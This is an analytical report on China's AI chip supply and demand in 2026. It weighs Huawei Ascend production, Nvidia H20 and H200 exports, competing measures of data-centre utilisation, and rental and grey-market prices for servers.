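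Huawei's revenue forecast gives some reason for caution about the 1.5 million figure. The company expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. At the Ascend 910B's 2024 price of about 120,000 yuan, $12 billion would equal sales of only about 700,000 chips. However, the 950PR may well be cheaper, and chips that Huawei installs in its own data centres may not appear as sales. The forecast dates from the spring, before the worst of the shortage.

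SemiAnalysis is much more optimistic about the factories that make the processors. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could make more than a million Ascend dies with only a single-digit percentage of its most advanced capacity. They calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every processor China could manufacture. With Chinese HBM alone, they expected it to make about 300,000.

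Patel and colleagues forecast too few Huawei chips for 2026 because they believed the company could not make a million without more foreign HBM. Huawei passed a million partly by building the 950PR around a slower type of memory, which they had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models. But their forecast for chips with Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000.

Others are less sure that the factories could deliver. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that the Ascend 950 has weaker specifications than the 910C it follows. McGuire takes this as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling and that TSMC in Taiwan made most or even all of the earlier processors. Epoch AI likewise thinks Huawei shrank the 950's dies because large ones suffer more defects on SMIC's production lines. CEIAS's *Where China's AI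 chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) lists memory and lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, among the hard bottlenecks.

In the supply experiment, foreign HBM would multiply Huawei's output within a year or so if SemiAnalysis is right about the factories. If McGuire's suspicion is right, a shortage of processors would soon limit the benefit of extra memory. Beijing's requests in trade talks suggest that memory was the tighter limit in 2025. Patel and colleagues note that Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

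### Will more chips make up for weaker ones?

In December 2025, McGuire estimated Huawei's AI chip production under two scenarios. His median scenario has Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and his aggressive scenario doubles each number. Later estimates for 2025 are close to the aggressive scenario, while Epoch's estimate for 2026 is halfway between the two.

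The error barely affects McGuire's conclusion, though his low median might look like advocacy because he favours keeping the export controls. Even in the aggressive case, Huawei's output is about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the median case, the share is under 3% and falls to 1%. The share falls because Nvidia increases production every year and replaces its chips with much faster ones, while Huawei's chips improve slowly.

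Epoch AI extends the comparison to 2028 by assuming that Huawei has only Chinese HBM. On that assumption, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much computing power overall. By 2028, Chinese memory makers should have cut the HBM gap to 11 times, but Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte will have grown to about 9 times. Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei. Huawei would be making around a million H100e a year, hardly more than it makes in 2026 using foreign memory and the slower memory in the 950PR.

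In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year in 2030. That would greatly increase China's supply, but would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

### What became of the H20 and the H200

Before Washington banned H20 sales in April 2025, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had ordered $12 billion of the chips. They had reportedly secured a million, but it was unclear whether all of them had arrived before the ban (TechNode, 2025, citing Nikkei Asia). Washington allowed sales again that summer, but in September China's internet regulator told the big technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times report in Free Malaysia Today's *China tells tech firms to stop buying Nvidia’s AI chips* (2025).

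The H200 is a far better chip for training than the H20. When the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell it to China, McGuire considered a case in which China got 3 million in 2026. Chinese chipmakers could not produce that much computing power in a year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each would get 750,000, enough to build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest running at the time.

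China has received hardly any of Nvidia's H200 chips. In the first week of January 2026, Beijing asked some companies to halt their H200 orders (RTÉ, *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*, citing The Information). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. Each company's US licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

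Beijing, not Washington, was holding up the chips. Washington had approved more than 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to a Reuters report in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, and nearly 900,000 AI chips in all, according to Hindustan Times. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, citing Reuters' unnamed sources, reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials had told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference.

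The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. Even at $15,000 each, about half the price of an H100 in 2024, that is only 160,000 chips, and Kessler's testimony makes large shipments before that quarter unlikely. Perhaps other buyers sent the rest to Hong Kong, or Nvidia had not yet recorded the revenue. The stockpile may also be smaller than Reuters' sources believed.

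McGuire thought that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. That is harder to believe after 2026, when Beijing gained access to a better chip but kept most of those chips out of China for the rest of the year. Beijing more likely wanted to protect the market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. The supply constraint on training in China is therefore partly Beijing's own choice, at least as long as Washington allows the sales.

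### Supply and demand in 2026

The most widely quoted figures for 2026 come from an October Financial Times report, in which industry insiders expected China to have a supply of 3.5 million AI chips and demand "far" above 5 million. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs* describes all 3.5 million as made in China. UDN's *陸企狂訂逾百萬顆NVIDIA遊戲與工作站晶片 補AI晶片缺口*, which gives a fuller account, reports that about a million of them come from factories abroad.

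Domestic production more than doubled during the year, which was less than chipmakers had planned. In August 2025 they were aiming to triple it, and Huawei was preparing three dedicated plants, according to another Financial Times report in tportal's *Utrka u proizvodnji AI čipova se zahuktava, Kina ima opake planove*.

The year's 3.5 million chips may provide only about 1.2 million H100e of computing power. Epoch's 1.5 million Ascends account for 880,000 H100e. The other 2 million chips would add only 340,000 if Huawei's Chinese rivals designed them and they average 0.17 H100e each, as the rivals' chips do in ChinaTalk's count. The year's supply would still equal two-thirds of all the computing power in China in the spring, so the stock is growing fast, though not by Nvidia's standards.

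CAICT's figures suggest an even tighter market. In the first quarter of 2026, demand for domestic AI computing power was 417% higher than a year earlier and supply was 128% higher, according to Caixin's *How U.S. Tech Blockade Sparked China’s AI Chip Boom* (2026). If supply had matched demand in early 2025, it would have covered about 44% of demand a year later, while the insiders' figures imply up to 70%. Neither source explains how it measures demand, and some of the demand for Chinese chips exists only because Beijing keeps Nvidia's out.

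The shortage is well documented. Huawei's 910C had sold out by late August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). In September Huawei admitted that it could not fully meet domestic demand and was limiting deliveries abroad (Reuters, cited in Компьютерное Обозрение, 2026, *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь*). Makers of servers and optical links were also short of components, and one fund manager did not expect relief before 2027 (The Business Times, *China’s AI suppliers can’t keep up as component shortages bite*). More orders are coming from a government-led plan, reported by Fortune (2026), to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, with Chinese companies supplying at least 80% of the core technology.

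Some buyers have turned to chips that Nvidia designed for gamers and graphics workstations, which US rules allow. Chinese technology companies bought more than a million of these in 2026. They are weaker than a 910C at most tasks, but they can process prompts and run software written for CUDA. Orders for the next model, the RTX Pro 5500, far exceed its supply. The Financial Times put them at over 2 million in October, and by November Bloomberg put them at about 6 million, worth some $70 billion. Buyers expected to receive about 1% of the chips they ordered within four months, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*. Companies that expect rationing often order more than they need, so these orders are weak evidence of how many chips China could use.

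The year's supply falls 1.5 million chips short of the insiders' minimum estimate of demand. At the average performance of that supply, the shortfall is about 520,000 H100e. If there are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, as Reuters reported, they would more than cover it, but they would not cover demand "far" above the minimum. They would make a bigger difference to training, because they would roughly double China's stock of Nvidia chips that are at least as fast as the H100.

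## How much of the installed capacity is in use

Many installed chips could be idle despite the chip shortage of 2026. The most specific figure is from the first half of 2024, when customers used about a third of the chip time in China's AI computing centres. The centres behind that figure probably held less than a third of the country's chips, and not the best ones. The best-known official figure for 2026, 71.4%, is the share of racks with equipment in them, which doesn't show how many chips were working.

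### Four measures under one name

Reports use "utilisation" to mean at least four different things. Zheng Zheng, deputy general manager of Shanghai Science and Technology Network Communication, distinguished three of them at an industry summit in November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). The fourth meaning comes from ordinary servers.

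- The rack-up rate is the share of a data centre's racks, the cabinets for servers, that contain equipment.
- The allocation rate is the share of installed chips assigned to a customer, whether or not they are working.
- Effective utilisation is the share of available chip time spent on productive work. Zheng thinks this should be the ultimate measure.
- CPU utilisation is how busy a server's general-purpose processors are. It has no fixed relation to the use of AI chips.

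Suppose a data centre has equipment in 80% of its racks and rents out 60% of its AI chips, and customers use those chips half the time. Its effective utilisation is 30%. A newspaper could accurately report that the centre is 80% full, 60% used or 70% idle, depending on whether it measured filled racks, rented chips or unused chip time.

Even effective utilisation doesn't measure how much computation a chip does while in use. CAICT considers 40–50% of a cluster's peak arithmetic throughput a good result for training.

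### The official 71.4%

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reported the 71.4% figure for the end of June 2026. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (Zhou and Tang, 2026), a Xinhua report, uses the Chinese term for the rack-up rate. Xinhua's English report, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), calls it the "overall utilization rate". AFPBB News' *中国のAI向け計算能力が2185EFLOPSに到達 人型ロボットは世界の過半数に* (2026), a Japanese report from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, uses a word meaning operating rate. Readers of either translation would think that China's computing facilities were busy 71.4% of the time.

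The other 28.6% of racks have no chips in them, so they are unused space rather than idle chips. A shortage of chips could even be the reason they are empty. The rate also covers computing facilities of every kind, most of which may have nothing to do with AI. In 2024 TMTPost put average rack use in the industry at under 60%, in ChinaTalk's translation. If the two figures count racks the same way, rack use has probably risen since then.

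(Zhou and Tang also give the precision of the 2,185 EFLOPS, which is 16-bit. That confirms the reading that best fits the chip counts.)

The government probably knows more than it publishes. Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said in July 2026 that a real-time database covered 70% of the country's computing resources and could show each centre's operating status, according to ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). Publishing a national rate of effective utilisation from that database would settle much of the argument.

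Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 a national platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities and could direct jobs to 110 EFLOPS of capacity. That is about 7% of the 1,590 EFLOPS of AI capacity in the same official report, so a central scheduler could have combined only a small share of the country's capacity at that point, even if every chip were suitable. The 7% is not a utilisation rate, because the owners of the other 93% may be using much of it.

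### Where the 32% comes from

TMTPost reported, in ChinaTalk's translation, that China's AI computing centres delivered 1.7 billion card-hours (one chip for one hour) in the first half of 2024, of which 560 million were in use. It gives the ratio as 32%, though it is closer to 33%. The figure is more useful than most because we can check the arithmetic.

That half-year had 182 days, or 4,368 hours, which converts card-hours into chips running around the clock:

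1.7 billion ÷ 4,368 ≈ 389,000 chips available

560 million ÷ 4,368 ≈ 128,000 chips in use

The idle time was therefore equal to about 261,000 chips doing nothing for six months.

"In use" could mean that a chip was working or only that someone had paid for it. CAICT's price survey found that centres usually quote fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular task) and inference by the card-hour, and pre-training by the server-month. If TMTPost's data came from bills, the 32% is an allocation rate, and effective utilisation was lower because customers don't keep rented chips constantly busy. But such bills could also miss servers that developers had rented by the month for pre-training, in which case the true rate was higher.

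The official total for June 2024 can't be used to work out what share of the country's AI capacity the 389,000 chips represented. That total was just over 76 EFLOPS, according to Liu (2024), in *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速*. At 16-bit precision, 76 EFLOPS is the capacity of only about 240,000 Nvidia A100s, so the sample would exceed the national total unless its chips were much weaker than A100s. CAICT gives 788 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision for June 2025, and capacity can hardly have grown tenfold in a year. The 2024 figure probably counts operations at a higher precision, which chips perform more slowly.

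A more believable estimate, based on chip counts, is that TMTPost's sample probably covered less than a third of the chips in China. IDC, which CAICT cites, put China's 2024 market at more than 2.7 million AI accelerator cards, a broader category than the H20s and Ascends in Caijing's million. If half of those cards had arrived by the end of June, the sample's 389,000 would be 29% of the 1.35 million delivered. Including chips from earlier years would lower that share, but late deliveries would raise it, and most of the year's H20s had not yet arrived in July.

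The third that TMTPost sampled was probably not typical. CAICT defines AI computing infrastructure as public infrastructure that provides computing services. If TMTPost used the term in that sense, its sample left out most of the chips that internet companies keep for their own use, and those companies bought most of the H20s. The sample would then over-represent telecom operators and local governments, whose data centres Caijing had already described as the idlest.

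In November 2025, CAICT likewise reported that load varied widely between AI computing centres and that those built by local governments and state-owned platforms had the most room to become more useful. But it also reported a usage rate above 80% since January 2023 at a centre in Ningbo, a large port city. In Lichuan, a county-level city in the mountains of Hubei, a centre passed 80% within three months of launching its model services, though CAICT's word there means "filled", so the figure is probably an allocation rate. CAICT chose both centres as examples of success, so they don't show how heavily most local centres are used.

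The total computing power from pooling the idle chips would depend heavily on the kind of chip. If all 261,000 had been Ascend 910Bs, they would have added up to about 89,000 H100e, not far short of the 100,000 H100s in Memphis. If they had been H20s, the total would have been 39,000 H100e.

### "Up to 80%" and "no more than 5%"

The best-known figure for unused capacity, 80%, has the weakest source. According to AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review wrote in March 2025, citing Chinese news outlets, that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were unused. Zuhair then reported in *Has the AI Data Center Bubble Popped in China* that 80% of China's AI computing resources were idle. This version omits "up to" and "newly built", which turns an upper limit for new data centres into an average for the whole country.

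New data centres start empty and take time to find customers, so a high idle rate among them is less alarming than it sounds. It's also unclear whether "unused" meant unrented chips, chips that nobody had switched on or empty buildings. TMTPost's 32% implies that 68% of chip time was idle, and new centres quite possibly did worse, so the 80% is consistent with the 32% but adds little to it.

Chen's interviews are better evidence than the percentage. According to TechSpot's summary, a new data centre in Zhengzhou gave local technology companies free computing vouchers and still struggled to find users, so price can't have kept them away. The centre probably had the wrong chips or services for local customers, or there were too few local customers.

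The claim that no more than 5% of privately held capacity is in use is probably about CPUs, not AI chips. TMTPost published it in November 2024, in a discussion of AI computing power. A month earlier, The Star had reported that the CPU use rate of privately held servers was below 5%, citing a report on the public cloud by the State Information Centre, a government research body. The number and the type of owner are the same, so TMTPost or its source very likely dropped the word "CPU".

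A company may well leave the processors in its payroll and email servers 95% idle, but it is much less likely to do this with AI chips that cost $12,000 each. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu own most of the H20s in China, and they are unlikely to have kept ordering more if 95% of their capacity had been free.

Besides the 5%, TMTPost gives ranges of 40–60% for the public cloud and 25–40% for government clouds. These may be CPU figures too. TMTPost also calls 40–60% a "reasonable" rate, so that range is a norm rather than a measurement of what Chinese clouds achieved. The ranges support an argument for moving more computing to the cloud. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, which both sell cloud services, had made that argument to several government departments.

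### How idle is normal?

No data centre uses all of its chip time, so using a third is less wasteful than it sounds. Demand for inference falls at night, operators keep spare chips for sudden peaks, and a chip may have to wait for data or for the next request. ChinaTalk assumes, based on published work and conversations with experts, that chips deployed for inference are busy 40–70% of the time. It assumes that training clusters work four months a year at 80%, which averages 27% over the year. A training cluster with TMTPost's 32% would be slightly above that average.

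By the stricter test of matching the public cloud's 40–60% utilisation, the centres in TMTPost's sample would have needed another 27,000 to 105,000 chips in use. That part of the idle capacity could fairly be blamed on bad deployment or weak demand, and it is much smaller than 261,000. If all of those chips were Ascend 910Bs, they would equal 9,000 to 36,000 H100e.

Neither standard is very firm, because the cloud range may describe CPUs and ChinaTalk's assumptions are an analyst's judgement. The best comparison would be with usage records from similar data centres in China and the United States. Better-organised operators also leave some chips idle, so only idleness above their level is evidence of fragmentation. The 32% is good evidence that some Chinese centres had spare capacity in early 2024, but it doesn't by itself show that they were unusual.

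### Working backwards from demand

ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate of April 2026 appears to avoid the need for the missing data. It calculates how many chips are needed for the work that Chinese AI systems do.

ChinaTalk estimates that all inference, from chatbots to video generation, takes 237,000 H100e running continuously. Business customers who call models from their own software account for about 50,000 of these, the largest single category, while some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000. ChinaTalk's central assumption is that chips serving users are busy about 55% of the time, so this workload requires an installed base of 431,000 H100e.

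Training needs a different calculation because it comes in bursts. ChinaTalk starts with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raises that by half, because it suspects Chinese developers of understating their computing. It then estimates the training runs of about 20 companies and state bodies, which total 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip that works four months a year at 80% provides 2,336 hours, so training needs about 128,000 H100e.

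Together the two come to about 558,000 H100e. This is ChinaTalk's minimum for the work it can identify, and it is only about a fifth of the supply-side count. (The demand-side article gives that count as about 2.7 million, slightly less than the 2.8 million that the medians for its four sources add up to.) ChinaTalk bridges the gap by assuming that just 20% of all the AI chips China has bought are doing anything at a given moment:

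558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The estimate closely matches the supply-side count, and the two analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished. But it depends on the 20% figure, which ChinaTalk assumed based on conversations and the range others had proposed. ChinaTalk's own range of 10–30% would give anything from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million, which is wide enough to agree with almost any plausible count.

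The calculation also counts some idle time twice. ChinaTalk attributes the low 20% figure partly to training hardware that sits idle between runs. But the 128,000 training chips already include that idle time, and the 431,000 inference chips include idle time between requests. On average, 237,000 chips are running inference and about 34,000 are running training (298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year), or 271,000 in all. If that is 20% of the fleet, the fleet is about 1.4 million H100e.

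| Share of the fleet running | Fleet by ChinaTalk's calculation, H100e | Fleet without the double count, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

Without the double count, the demand estimate matches the supply-side count only if about 10% of the fleet is running, the bottom of ChinaTalk's range. Such a low rate is hard to believe. The supply-side count includes about a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, almost twice the 558,000 that ChinaTalk thinks they need in total, and companies don't usually pay for that much capacity and leave it idle. Either they rent much less than the supply-side count suggests, or Chinese AI needs far more computing than ChinaTalk could identify.

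It is at least as likely that ChinaTalk undercounted the workload. ChinaTalk says its method will miss any use it didn't think of, and it is least confident in its estimate of 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial systems. If the true workload is larger, more than 20% of the fleet is in use. The 20% figure depends on the assumption that the workload estimate is complete, so it doesn't establish that China's chips are mostly idle.

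The estimate is more useful for showing how fast a surplus can disappear. ChinaTalk notes that global token use has grown about fivefold a year. It concludes that if Chinese inference grew fivefold in 2026 and utilisation stayed at 20%, China would need about 11 million H100e. But companies would surely use their idle chips first. With the fleet fixed at 2.8 million H100e and ChinaTalk's other assumptions unchanged, fivefold growth would raise utilisation from 20% to about 82%, provided the idle chips could do the new work. A country could therefore go from a surplus to a shortage in a year, even if its fleet didn't shrink.

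### Shortage and surplus in 2026

Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reported in July that rapidly growing token use was causing shortages of advanced capacity while some of China's lower- and mid-tier capacity remained underused. Liang blames incompatible software, poor coordination of supply and demand, and inadequate scheduling. A CAICT report from April lists similar problems that are increasingly holding the industry back, namely mixed hardware in different regions, network bottlenecks and the difficulty of matching supply to demand.

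Sellers of computing power naturally stress the shortage. Dong Longfei, a senior vice-president of the chipmaker Moore Threads, said in July that computing power was in short supply and compared the moment to a railway boom that uses up all the cement (Yang 2026, *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*). In November Xie Rendong of Tencent Financial Cloud said that demand was growing three times faster than supply, according to Yicai Global. CAICT's first-quarter figures show a similar ratio, 417% against 128%, so Xie may have been repeating them.

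Zheng Zheng, who spoke at the same summit as Xie, gave a more useful account. According to Yicai Global, he said the real problem was having too much computing power and too little at the same time, because of mismatches in chip type, time and place. These mismatches don't matter equally for frontier training.

The mismatch in time arises because demand varies over the day. Capacity is tight at peak hours and idle at others, and there is no off-peak pricing to even out demand. Lower off-peak prices would help customers whose work can wait, such as a company with a large batch of documents to process, but would do little for a large training run, which needs thousands of chips together for weeks. Some of the idle time in any national average is off-peak time that a developer can't turn into a larger cluster.

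The geographic mismatch is that regions with cheap power lack customers, who are concentrated in regions short of power. Western China had 32.6% of the country's AI capacity in June 2026, according to ITHome. Distance is a handicap for services that have to answer users quickly, but it hardly matters for training, as the clusters rented in Malaysia show. A shortage of training capacity should therefore bring customers to a remote data centre that has a large cluster of good chips. If a remote data centre stays empty during such a shortage, its chips, network or staff are more likely to be the main reason than distance.

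The last mismatch, in chip type, matters most for frontier training. Zheng said that training needs large clusters while inference needs small groups of chips, and that chips also differ in performance, software and connection speed. A customer may therefore not find suitable chips even when there is enough capacity in total. Part of this mismatch is fragmentation, because good chips in small groups could train large models if they were together. The rest is a shortage of good chips, which moving weak ones into the same building would not fix. Neither Zheng nor Liang gave figures for either part.

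Huawei has made about 600,000 of its weaker Ascend 910B chips. If all of them were idle, using them would add about 204,000 H100e, which is an upper limit because some are certainly in use. Supply fell short of the industry's minimum estimate of demand in 2026 by 520,000 H100e, more than twice that amount, so idle 910Bs could not have ended the shortage. For a single training run, however, 204,000 H100e would be a lot, twice the 2024 benchmark of 100,000 H100s. Even if only a quarter of the 910Bs were idle, they would provide about 51,000 H100e, more than a large buyer got from a year of H20 purchases in 2024, but a developer would still have to get 150,000 chips to work on one job.

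## What rental prices say about shortage and surplus

Rental prices are a useful check on utilisation figures, because an owner with idle chips has a reason to cut the rent. Good chips were scarce in China in autumn 2026. Eight H100s cost more to rent than they had two years earlier, although the chips had aged, and servers with Nvidia's banned B300 chips sold for several times their American price. Huawei's Ascend 910B, however, rented for about half as much as an old Nvidia chip with similar computing power, and it was cheapest in western China.

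### What each explanation predicts

Rents for every kind of chip fall in a glut, but in a general shortage they all rise, because customers who can't get an H100 bid for other chips. If fragmentation is the problem, a few servers in a remote county are cheap to rent, while a large cluster of the same chips on a fast network costs more per chip.

Both a shortage of good chips and fragmentation leave weak chips cheap to rent, so telling them apart requires comparing prices for the same chip across locations and lot sizes. If a single H100 server in Inner Mongolia rents for nearly as much as each server in a block of a hundred in Shanghai, the chip itself is scarce.

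### Eight H100s for a month

Suppliers usually rent out H100s in servers of eight and quote a price per month. KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic*, a translated 36Kr report from late 2024, gives 120,000 to 180,000 yuan for early that year and about 75,000 ten months later. It lists these prices "per card", which must be a mistake. Even at 75,000 yuan per card, three months' rent would exceed the black-market peak price of 200,000 yuan for an H100, yet the same article says that an H100 data centre can take over five years to break even. TechSpot's summary of MIT Technology Review's March 2025 article gives the fall from 180,000 to 75,000 yuan for a whole server. The 75,000 yuan price usually quoted for early 2025 may therefore be several months older.

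The best source for 2026 is Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a company that reports metal prices and has published daily rents for AI chips since July. In the week to 24 September, H100 servers in the Yangtze Delta, the region around Shanghai, rented for 78,000 to 87,000 yuan, with an average of 82,500, according to SMM's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000*. Counting 720 hours in a month, SMM converts the average to a rate per chip-hour:

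82,500 ÷ (8 × 720) ≈ 14.3 yuan

That is about $2.14 at late November's exchange rate.

SMM's newest figure, reported in Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026), is 16.535 yuan per chip-hour on 20 November, or about 95,000 yuan a month for eight chips. This is a composite, not the rent of an H100 server. It averages the rents of H100s, A100s, H20s, Ascend 910Bs and gaming chips after converting them to H100 equivalents. A100s and H20s cost more than H100s per unit of arithmetic, so the composite could have been above the H100's own rent in September too. The November figure therefore doesn't show that H100 rents rose by 15% in two months.

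The server's rent rose only 10%, from 75,000 to 82,500 yuan, but an ageing chip should get cheaper. An industry veteran told 36Kr that rents for typical chips fall by about 80% over five years, or roughly 27% a year. At that rate, the 75,000-yuan server would have rented for about 40,000 yuan by September 2026, about half the actual rent. Resale prices have recovered even more. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports a September quote of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server, about as high as the grey-market peak, which Sun puts at over 3 million.

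Rents rose outside China as well. The price of one-year H100 contracts went from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). So some of the increase in China would probably have happened without export controls.

### Which chips are cheap

Dividing the server rents SMM quoted in September and October 2026 by each server's computing power in H100e gives a price per H100e that can be compared across chip types.

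| Eight-chip server | Monthly rent, yuan | H100e per server | Yuan per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, five-year contract | 132,000 | 8 | 16,500 |
| H100, Yangtze Delta average | 82,500 | 8 | 10,300 |
| H800, one-year contract | 69,000 | 8 | 8,600 |
| Ascend 910C, in a cluster | 66,000 | 6.2 | 10,700 |
| H20, Beijing area | 43,000 | 1.2 | 36,000 |
| A100, Yangtze Delta average | 37,500 | 2.5 | 15,000 |
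| Ascend 910B | 15,000 to 20,000 | 2.7 | 5,500 to 7,400 |

The H20 is by far the most expensive per H100e because its customers are paying for its memory.

The most useful comparison is between the A100 and the Ascend 910B, which have similar arithmetic speed on paper. According to SMM, an A100 server in the Chengdu-Chongqing region rented for 37,000 yuan and a 910B server for about 18,800. Both prices come from the same region, so location can't explain the gap. The most likely reason is that developers depend on Nvidia's software. Counting compute in H100e gives the two chips equal weight, even though customers pay about half as much for the 910B.

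Customers seem to take Huawei's newer 910C more seriously. In September SMM reported a cluster of 158 servers for rent at 66,000 yuan each, the largest set of Chinese-made chips in its data. Per H100e, that is slightly more than an H100 costs. If the 910C performs at 60% of an H100, as it did in DeepSeek's tests, it costs about a third more than an H100 for the same performance. Some customers may be paying extra because Beijing wants them to use Chinese chips. The owner was also offering the cluster in five batches of 16 to 48 servers, so a customer renting one batch would get at most 384 chips.

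The H800 is the only chip in its family whose rent kept falling. A one-year contract cost 69,000 yuan in September, down from 76,000 in August, while H100s on similar terms cost 87,000. SMM concludes that demand is moving towards better chips. The H800's main weakness is its slower links between chips, so its discount of about a fifth partly reflects how much renters value chips that work well together. However, the September quote covered only two servers.

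### Place and lot size

H100s rent for only slightly less in western China. In mid-September, SMM's index put the average at 81,000 yuan in the west, which includes Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and Gansu, less than 2% below the Yangtze Delta's 82,500. The 910B rented for 29% less in the west than around Beijing, at 13,750 yuan compared with 19,500. Customers will rent H100s wherever they are available, but they have enough choice of 910Bs to be selective about location.

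Customers also pay more for 910B servers that the owner can move. In eastern China, these cost 20,000 yuan a month in September, a third more than the 15,000 yuan SMM found online for the same model. This difference of about 5,000 yuan is the closest thing to a market price for fragmentation, since customers pay it to have the same chip where they want it. Moving the servers was already a problem in July, when SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026) reported rents of 13,500 to 15,000 yuan in the Yangtze Delta.

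On five-year contracts, H200s in the north-west rented for 132,000 yuan per server in a lot of 64 servers and 128,000 in a lot of 256, according to SMM (2026). If large clusters were the scarce item, the larger lot should have cost more per server. Around Shanghai, H100 servers cost 84,000 yuan each in a lot of 128 on a five-year lease, compared with 87,000 each for four servers on a one-year lease. Short leases usually cost more, so the difference in lease length may hide a premium for size in the Shanghai prices.

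A fast network does earn a premium:

- H20 servers in the south-west with InfiniBand, a fast network for linking servers, cost 53,000 yuan, against 39,000 and 46,000 for the same model in the east, as SMM's *16 H20 units in Southwest China quoted at 53,000* reports. The higher price also included power and tax, which may account for part of the difference.
- H200s that plug into a server as ordinary cards cost 98,000 yuan for five years, against at least 120,000 for the version with Nvidia's fastest links between the eight chips.

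These figures are some evidence that fragmentation is not the main problem for Nvidia chips, but only at small scale. The 256-server lot has 2,048 chips, about 2% of the 100,000 in the 2024 benchmark. SMM has no quote for a cluster of 10,000 chips or more, where scarcity could well add a large premium.

Some customers couldn't find H100s at the prices they offered. In early September, one offered 100,000 yuan a month for a three-month lease, 18% above the top of the usual range, and found none. Another, who wanted 16 servers for three months at 90,000 yuan, was willing to take ten H200 servers instead. SMM concluded that deals now depended more on availability than on price. But three-month leases are unattractive to owners who can get five-year contracts, so the failed offer mostly shows that few H100s were available for short leases.

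### What a B300 costs in China

The price of a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 chips rose more than fivefold in about a year. Reuters reported a price of about 4 million yuan in late 2025 and 7 million in April. Three resellers later told the South China Morning Post that the price had been about 22 million yuan for several weeks, up from about 15 million a few months earlier, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026).

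Estimates of the price gap between China and the rest of the world vary, mainly because reporters use different foreign prices. The South China Morning Post's range of $770,000 to $1.2 million for American servers makes the Chinese price 2.5 to 4 times as high. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Tom's Hardware), citing the Financial Times, gives $2.8 million in China in October against $600,000 abroad, or nearly five times. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a markup of five to six times and prices of up to $3.4 million. Many of the listings may not be real offers. *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* (Hindustan Times) reports warnings from people in the trade that many sellers could be middlemen or scammers.

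Washington was willing to license the H200, but Beijing's own restrictions raised its price on the mainland. In September, dealers in Hong Kong asked $693,000 to $750,000 for an H200 server, in one case on condition that it did not enter the mainland. In Shenzhen, just across the border, the price was 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, which is 20 to 30% more.

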